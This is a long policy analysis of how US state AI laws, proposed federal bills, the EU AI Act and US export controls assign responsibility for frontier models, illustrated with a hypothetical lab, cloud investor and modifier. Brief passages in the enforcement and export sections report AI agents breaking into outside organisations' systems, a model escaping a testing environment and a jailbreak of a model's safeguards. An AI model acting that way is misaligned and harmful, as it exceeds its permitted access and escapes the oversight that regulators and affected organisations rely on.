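The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, drafted a federal statute in 2025 that defines control. Under his *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a company controls another if it has at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence".

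The first two tests are easy to apply, and the Cloud Company meets neither. The third is open-ended, and Ball does not explain what counts as a controlling influence. American banking law has a very similar three-part test, and the Federal Reserve presumes that a company controls a bank if it owns a third or more of the bank's total equity, even if that equity carries no votes. If a court adopted this approach, the Cloud Company's 40% stake would probably make it an affiliate.

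Ball also defines a developer by its decisions, as whoever determines the objectives of training or fine-tuning and also "performs or directs training, fine-tuning, or release" of the model. A company that commissions a model and sets its objectives would clearly qualify, even if a contractor ran the training. Under SB 53, whether that company qualifies depends on how a court reads "initiated".

A developer must meet both conditions, so a licensor that could veto a launch but had no say over the objectives of training would have no duties. Neither would the Cloud Company. If two companies set the objectives together, and one trained the model while the other decided when to release it, both would be developers. Ball does not explain how they should share the work.

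His main safety duty, to publish a framework, applies to any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months, regardless of revenue. The total includes spending by "affiliates under common control", which certainly covers two subsidiaries of the same parent but may not cover the parent. The Lab has spent $3 billion, so it would have to publish a framework as long as at least a third of that was for frontier research.

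### The FRONTIER Act and the missing direct parent

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the states' phrase about training or initiating training. Like Illinois's definition, it omits the phrase about intending to use enough computing power.

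The bill has two higher tiers, based on the revenue and AI development spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers need a framework and an annual audit. Very large ones must also hire an independent, government-licensed organisation to assess continually whether their safety measures are adequate.

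A spending test covers a well-funded lab before it has many customers, but the bill's revenue test partly cancels this effect. If the Lab had spent its $3 billion before making its first sale, it would not be large under the bill unless an affiliate's revenue counted. Under Ball's draft, its spending alone would require it to publish a framework.

The July definition of an affiliate covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary", but it does not mention direct control. Suppose a cloud company directly bought all the shares of a lab that had no revenue. Read literally, the bill would not count the cloud company's revenue, because there would be no intermediary. If the cloud company bought the lab through a holding company, its revenue would count.

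This is probably a drafting error. The state laws refer to control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", and someone may have dropped the first half of the phrase. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, says that the higher tiers include affiliates and makes no exception for a direct parent. A court might correct the error by considering the bill's purpose, but the literal text would support a lab that wanted to avoid the higher tier.

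The July bill might also fail to cover a partner with its own copy of a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensee that had the weights but had never trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer, so the order might not bind it. According to the summary, no other federal power could be used to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the Cloud Company had a copy of the Lab's model, the government could stop the Lab from running it but might be unable to stop the Cloud Company.

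*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July version would have overridden the frontier laws in all three states, while the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The revision may also have changed the definitions, so the gaps in the July text may be gone.

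Hashim and colleagues describe two other proposals before Congress in early December, neither of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone released an advanced model. In a licensing system, the definition of a developer also determines who has to apply. If a cloud company sold a lab's model inside its own product, the law would have to specify whether the lab's approval covered both companies.

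The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, could also require companies to limit the "inputs" to frontier development. Computing capacity is one of these inputs, so a limit on the Lab could reduce what the Cloud Company sells to it, even if only the Lab were legally required to comply.

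### The Lab and the Cloud Company under each test

The Cloud Company is not a developer under any of these texts, because it did not train the model, initiate the training or set its objectives. The table shows whether the Cloud Company's figures would still affect the Lab's duties.

| | Is the Lab a developer? | Do the Cloud Company's figures count? | Result for the Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, with 2×10^26 FLOP | Only if it "controls" the Lab, which is unlikely | Lighter duties |
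| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, same test | Same test, also unlikely | Lighter duties and no ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, nearly the same test | Same test, also unlikely | Lighter duties, no ownership statement and no audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, nearly the same test | No, since it has no control through an intermediary | Large on its own revenue and spending, but not very large |
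| Ball's draft | Yes, since it set the objectives and ran the training | Only if it has a "controlling influence", which is arguable | Must publish a framework because of its own spending |

The enacted laws are the most lenient towards the Lab, even though it has spent $3 billion on AI. The two proposals that count spending would give the Lab the heavier duties, and no one would have to decide who controls it.

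The Cloud Company would clearly be an affiliate under Ball's draft if its 40% stake carried votes. The result under the state laws would depend on who owned the other 60%. A 40% shareholder can often win votes when the remaining shares are widely spread, but not when another investor has a majority.

### How later training counts

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York and Illinois use the same words. This wording plainly prevents a lab from lowering its total by splitting its own work into several smaller runs. It is less clear how the wording applies to a company that retrains someone else's model.

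On a cumulative reading, the Modifier is a frontier developer because all 2.8×10^26 of the retrained model's operations count. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" supports this reading, because it doesn't require the developer to have built the earlier model.

On the other reading, only the Modifier's own 8×10^25 operations count, so it has no duties. This reading relies on the condition in California and New York that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, since the Modifier did not use the computing power in the original run. Illinois lacks this separate condition, so the cumulative reading is slightly easier to defend there, although the Illinois definition still refers to a person who trains a model "using" enough computing power.

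Both readings have awkward results. On the cumulative reading, a start-up that fine-tuned the Lab's model with 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of the original run, would also be a frontier developer, because the total would still exceed 10^26. This doesn't seem to fit a law aimed at a few very large developers. But if only the Modifier's own work counts, the retrained model is a frontier model with no developer responsible for its latest version, and the Lab would have published a report on a model that no longer behaved the same way.

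SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it. The Modifier would have passed both thresholds and been responsible for its own version of the model. Its 8×10^25 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which would cost roughly $110 million at $2 an hour.

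New York's original RAISE Act also went further than the final one. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models that took over $5 million of computing power to make by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

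The amended Act has no distillation rule. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers is a new model, so the Act probably doesn't cover it unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The amendment also replaced the original Act's test for large developers, a threshold of $100 million in total computing costs, with California's revenue test. By the same rough arithmetic, the Lab's original run cost about $280 million, which would have made the Lab a large developer under the original test.

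Under Ball's draft, whoever fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights is the developer of the resulting version, however little computing power the work took. That developer is responsible for the new version but would have to publish a framework only if its research spending reached $1 billion.

The July FRONTIER bill counts any later "substantial modification" toward a model's total training compute. But it defines that phrase in terms of deployment, with examples such as publishing the model's weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune it. None of these necessarily uses any training compute, so the definition fits badly into a rule for counting operations. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria. EU guidance avoids adding up two companies' work by comparing the compute used for the modification with a third of the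 compute used for the original model.

### The White House accord

The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. These don't need to define "developer" because the companies sign by name. *What's In A Name?*, a November article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

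A Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names six companies that had agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list includes Google but not the other two main cloud investors, Amazon and Microsoft, despite their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google, Nvidia and SpaceX supply or finance other labs, but they also train their own models, so their presence on the list is not evidence that the White House holds suppliers or investors responsible for a lab's models. Anthropic's auditor could examine Anthropic's copy of its contract with Amazon, but Amazon would not have promised to answer the auditor's questions about it.

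## Whom does the European Union hold responsible as the provider?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the European market under its own name, whether it trained the model itself or had someone else train it. A company that trains a frontier model for another company may therefore have no duties as a provider in the EU, although it would be a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois.

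### Developing a model and putting a name on it

Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops one, or has one developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark, with or without payment. A company has to meet both conditions, so a lab that trains a model but has not offered it to anyone in the EU is not yet a provider. Going by the wording, a reseller that puts its brand on a model it did not build or order is not a provider either. A company that rebrands someone else's high-risk AI system does become the provider of that system, but the Act has no matching rule for models.

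The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They don't apply to other EU laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, for example as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The company can be based anywhere, but a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

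The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the American threshold.

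Under this test, the heavier duties depend on the model and not on the company's revenue, so the argument about affiliates doesn't arise. The Lab used 2×10^26 FLOP, 20 times the threshold, so it would have all of these duties once it released the model in Europe. In the three American states it would probably have only the lighter duties, unless the Cloud Company controlled it.

The definition also leaves out the Cloud Company, which neither developed the model nor ordered it. Holding a 40% stake, having a board observer and supplying every chip would not make the company a provider, because the definition does not mention influence.

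The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the Lab's turnover is $6 million, so its limit would be €15 million. If the Cloud Company had ordered the same model and sold it under its own brand, the limit would be about $3 billion.

### Contractors, hosts and consortia

Under the guidelines, a company that hires another to develop a model and then markets that model is the provider. The contractor has none of a provider's duties, even if it did all the training. The contractor may be the only one with full records of the training data and tests, so the provider needs a contract that gives it access to them.

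Who counts as the provider of Apple's newest models could depend on Google's role. If Google trained them on Apple's behalf, Apple would be the provider. If Google licensed an existing Gemini model and Apple built it into its products, Google would be the provider of the model. Apple would then be responsible only for the AI system (the product built around the model), which is subject to separate rules.

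When a company uploads its model to an online repository, the company remains the provider, not the repository's host. The guidelines don't cover cloud marketplaces, but the same reasoning suggests that the Cloud Company could list the Lab's model under the Lab's name without becoming its provider.

When a model is developed for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. The guidelines contain no test for identifying the coordinator. While SpaceX and Cursor were still separate companies training a model together, each could have argued that the other was the coordinator, since SpaceX had the data centre and Cursor had the coding product. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor made the question much less important.

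Naming the coordinator as the provider gives regulators one company to contact. But the other members don't have a provider's duties, so the coordinator has to rely on its agreement with them to get their data or have them make changes.

### When a partner takes the model to Europe

A lab can become a provider without itself selling anything in the EU. Suppose the Lab licenses its model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Once the product is on the EU market, the Commission considers the model to be on that market too, and the Lab to be its provider.

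Partners sometimes put a model into use before its developer does. If Microsoft had run its Indian test of GPT-4 in Europe under the present rules, OpenAI would probably have been the model's provider, even though OpenAI's directors didn't know the model was in use.

The Lab can avoid this by ruling out "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use inside other companies' systems. A company that then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. The guidelines do not specify whether a sentence in the licence is enough or whether the Lab also has to enforce it.

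The software company would have difficulty carrying out these duties, because it would have to evaluate and document a model with systemic risk that it had not trained and might be able to access only through the Lab's servers. The rule ensures that someone in the supply chain is responsible, but it does not ensure that this company has the information or technical access to do the work.

### Who modified the model?

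When a model changes after its release, the Commission first has to establish who changed it. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an API. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a lab's servers. To fine-tune a model this way, the customer supplies the training examples, but the training runs on the lab's computers and the lab usually keeps the new weights.

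The lab may then count as the company that modified the model. If so, the modified model is still the lab's own, and the lab has the duties that come with it. A customer that downloads the weights and retrains them on its own chips is much more likely to count as the modifier.

The footnote is the closest the guidelines come to a test of practical control, but it concerns control over a set of files, not over a company. The Lab decides who can access its weights on the Cloud Company's machines, so it seems to have the relevant control. The answer would be less clear if the Cloud Company held its own licensed copy and offered customers a fine-tuning service. In that case, the customer would choose the changes, the Cloud Company would hold the weights, and the Lab might not know about the changes at all.

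### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that further trains or alters a model first built by someone else. The Commission considers it a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

A third of the Lab's 2×10^26 FLOP is about 6.7×10^25. The Modifier used 8×10^25, so it is the provider of the retrained model.

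The guidelines set a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate the original compute | Threshold if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| The Lab's model, 2×10^26 FLOP, with systemic risk | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
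| A model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, without systemic risk | 2×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

For the Lab's model, the fallback threshold is 20 times lower than the one based on the Lab's figure. A company that retrained the model with 10^25 FLOP would be far below the threshold if it knew that figure, but three times above the fallback if it couldn't find out. The Lab could therefore cause a customer to count as a provider by keeping the figure secret.

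The guidelines also accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the Modifier estimated the Lab's compute at 2.6×10^26 FLOP, which is within that margin, the Modifier's threshold would rise to about 8.7×10^25 FLOP and it would no longer be a provider. The rule therefore doesn't give a reliable answer for a company this close to the threshold.

The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If the Lab hired the Modifier to do the retraining, the result would still be the Lab's model, however much compute it took.

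### What the Modifier has to do

As a provider, the Modifier has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and its summary of training data also cover only the data it added. The Lab remains the provider of the original version.

The risk duties are wider, because the guidelines don't limit them to the modification. Such a limit would be hard to apply, since a dangerous ability might come partly from the Lab's training and partly from the Modifier's. Because the Lab's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the retrained one does too. The Modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before the retraining ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure its copy of the weights.

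### Cursor's Composer and Kimi

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold. Eight months later, Cursor released Composer 2, which seems to have passed it easily.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its base model after comparing models on coding knowledge and other tests. Cursor continued pre-training it on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. If the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, as eWeek reported, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the threshold.

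The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the same figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a slightly different measure. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives a higher share for the next version, putting the additional training at 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights, so Cursor's training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the original model's, or 17 times the threshold.

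Cursor does not explain how it calculated the 85%, and the method matters because, for models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts, and that compute might not count. Still, Composer 2.5 would fall below a third only if Cursor had overstated its share enormously.

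By a rough calculation, Composer may also have systemic risk as the Act defines it. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot has reported training it on roughly 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. But when a company builds on existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. If Kimi accounts for 15% of that total, Composer 2.5 took nearly 4×10^25 FLOP. Cursor could then have heavier duties for Composer than Moonshot had for Kimi.

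Cursor could best defend itself by arguing that Composer is not a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, even if training it took a great deal of compute, and Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering. But the guidelines count code as text, and the technical report mentions uses such as answering questions and writing plans. Composer 2 also started with Kimi's general abilities, so the defence would depend on how much of them it had kept.

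Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor accessed Kimi through a platform that another company, Fireworks, hosts for training and running models. If Fireworks held the weights during part of the training, control of the weights would not clearly identify Cursor as the provider. But Cursor chose the data and the goals and put its name on the result, so it remains the most likely provider of any version it offers in the EU.

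### Why the Commission uses compute, and what critics say

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

The Commission set the threshold for modifiers relative to the compute used to train the original model, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would treat the same change differently depending on the size of the model. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will alter the risks, so the modifier should assess them.

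This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is doubtful. Weakening safety training can take very little compute, so a company that did this to the Lab's model would normally stay far below the threshold. In principle, the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, because the underlying test is a significant change in risk and the one-third figure is only an indicator. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes the figure as though it were the test itself, and stresses that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider.

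A relative threshold also rises with the size of the original model. A company could use 6×10^25 FLOP to retrain the Lab's model without crossing the threshold. That is six times the amount at which the Act presumes that a wholly new model has systemic risk.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that a model complies after a modification below the threshold. The model's documentation may therefore go out of date, even though new training data can change its biases and risks. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible. The provider would find this responsibility hard to carry out for a model with published weights, because it may never learn that the modified version exists.

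Lawyers have also found the rule imprecise. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the Commission will judge case by case what counts as a significant change, and that the one-third test is hard to apply when the original model's compute is unknown.

It is unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since the original text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model. It dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which is weak evidence of a new version.

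The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has published further answers to companies' questions. Under these answers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a modifier's obligations may depend on both its operational control over the resulting system and the extent of the modification. This could give practical control more weight than the one-third rule does, but CADE's summary does not define operational control.

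### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider, so a partner with no say over a lab's safety work can still complain about it to a regulator.

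The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

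By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to check providers' claims about their compute, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This is a particular problem for the one-third rule, which compares figures from two companies.

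Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December. These could test whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions. Coverage is in doubt because a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release.

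The Commission reasonably considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and the Act can require a company to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends. But if the courts read the definition of a provider narrowly, a lab could cause serious harm with an unreleased model without yet being its provider. California's SB 53 avoids this gap because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training.

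## Whom do export controls hold responsible?

American export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain foreign recipients, and the company that makes the transfer usually has to obtain it. A lab does not need an export licence just to train a model in the United States, however capable the model is. SB 53 gives a lab duties from the start of training, but the same lab may have no duties under export law until it gives a foreigner something the rules control.

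### Exporters, end users and parents

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian products with military uses. Under these regulations, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to decide whether and how an item is sent abroad. The end user is the person abroad who receives and uses the item, not a shipping agent or other middleman. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Both can require a licence, so a foreign company that holds American chips can have duties of its own.

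A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A lab that showed controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its San Francisco office would have exported it to China.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. Advanced AI chips already need a licence if that parent is based in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore.

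Suppose the Cloud Company ships chips to its own data centre in Norway and the Lab trains a model on them over the internet. The Cloud Company is both the exporter and the end user. The Lab has traditionally been neither, because it never receives the chips.

### The 50% rule

BIS publishes lists of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. The best known is the Entity List. A listing used to apply only to the company BIS named, so a legally separate subsidiary could still buy, although its ownership was a reason for the seller to be careful.

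In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The rule depends on ownership alone, so an exporter doesn't have to work out who runs the buyer. The US Treasury already used a similar test for financial sanctions.

| Who owns the buyer | What the exporter must do under the Affiliates Rule |
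|---|---|
| One listed company owns 50% | Treat the buyer as if it were listed |
| One listed company owns 49% | Investigate further, because a large minority stake is a warning sign |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% | Treat the buyer as if it were listed, under the stricter of the two owners' restrictions |
| A listed company owns an unknown share | Find out the percentage or obtain a licence |

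If the 49% buyer also shares directors with its listed owner, the exporter has a second warning sign and must satisfy itself that the goods will not end up with that owner. The exporter may then sell to the buyer without a licence. It needs a licence to sell to the 50% buyer, even if the owner has never interfered in the business. An exporter that gets the percentage wrong can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake.

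Because the rule adds stakes together, it can cover a company that no listed owner controls. If the Lab were a foreign company and the Cloud Company were on the Entity List, the Cloud Company's 40% stake would not by itself bring the Lab under the rule. A second listed investor with 10% would bring the total to 50%, and the rule would then cover the Lab even if the two investors had never spoken. The Cloud Company's lack of votes would probably not matter, because the test is ownership.

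None of this is currently in force. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. For now, the lists' restrictions don't apply to a subsidiary that BIS has not listed by name, however much of it listed parties own, and its ownership is only a warning sign. The rule will apply again in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

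In October 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, had objected to how much the rule covered, arguing that it risked restricting legitimate trade and weakening American companies against foreign competitors (SIA, 2025). An exporter with thousands of customers would have to trace the owners of each one, and private companies in many countries don't publish their shareholders.

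### From model weights to rented chips

BIS has tried several ways of controlling AI itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, such as the Lab's model. Whoever sent the weights abroad would have needed the licence, so if the Cloud Company had decided to copy them to a foreign data centre, it could have been the exporter of a model it had not trained.

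BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. It rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and deleted the special category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chips posed a different problem because a Chinese company could rent them abroad instead of importing them. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

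BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025, when it issued guidance that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese parties, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. American companies and citizens who knowingly supported such training could need one too. Both requirements depend on what the model will be used for, which a cloud company rarely knows.

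The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 replaces most of that inquiry with questions about the amount of computing power and the customer's headquarters. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule applies whatever those companies use the computing power for, except systems that recommend products or posts.

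A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about 21 years to train the Lab's model. The rule therefore applies even to customers who rent far too few chips to train a frontier model on those chips alone.

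### What a cloud company must check

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a foreign data centre later begins to supply a covered customer above the limit, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. A cloud company can therefore become responsible for a transfer even if the chips stay in its building and only the customer changes. A data centre that was already supplying such a customer above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

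The cloud company needs to know where each large customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is and how much computing power it uses. BIS also expects checks for any direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as one. The duty still applies when a customer goes through a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access.

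The licence duty depends on "knowledge", which export law defines to include awareness that something is highly probable. A regulator can infer this awareness from a company's deliberate failure to look. The Cloud Company could not rely on a customer's Singapore address if the invoices went to Beijing.

The required checks cover more cases than the licence requirement does. Suppose the Modifier is based in Singapore, an investor in Shanghai owns 40% of it, and it rents 2,000 H100s from the Cloud Company in Japan. The Cloud Company has to check for the Shanghai stake, but the stake probably doesn't mean it needs a licence. A 40% investor is not normally an ultimate parent, though that could change if the investor had the power to direct the Modifier.

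A company can also benefit from where its parent is headquartered. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS fears smuggling. It makes an exception for buyers whose ultimate parent is American, as long as the exporter files reports. The Cloud Company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

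The rule still regulates the movement of chips, so it does not appear to apply to a data centre in the United States whose chips never left the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access itself.

### The June 2026 order

Five months before that rule, Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its more powerful Mythos model. Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS had regularly used such private letters to tell chip companies that they needed a licence to supply particular customers. This letter was the first to restrict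 access to a model for all foreigners worldwide.

The letter required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the acts covered included releasing a model to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

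The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, but it considered this jailbreak minor. It had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people register for a cloud service without giving their nationality and can easily disguise their location.

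On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

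### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

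Both grounds were open to challenge. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The firm also points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A Claude customer sends questions and receives answers but does not receive the model's weights.

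The government could have argued that the answers themselves were controlled technology. According to an article in Lawfare, this argument is plausible for outputs that would help with a cyberattack, but it is "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The letter also targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

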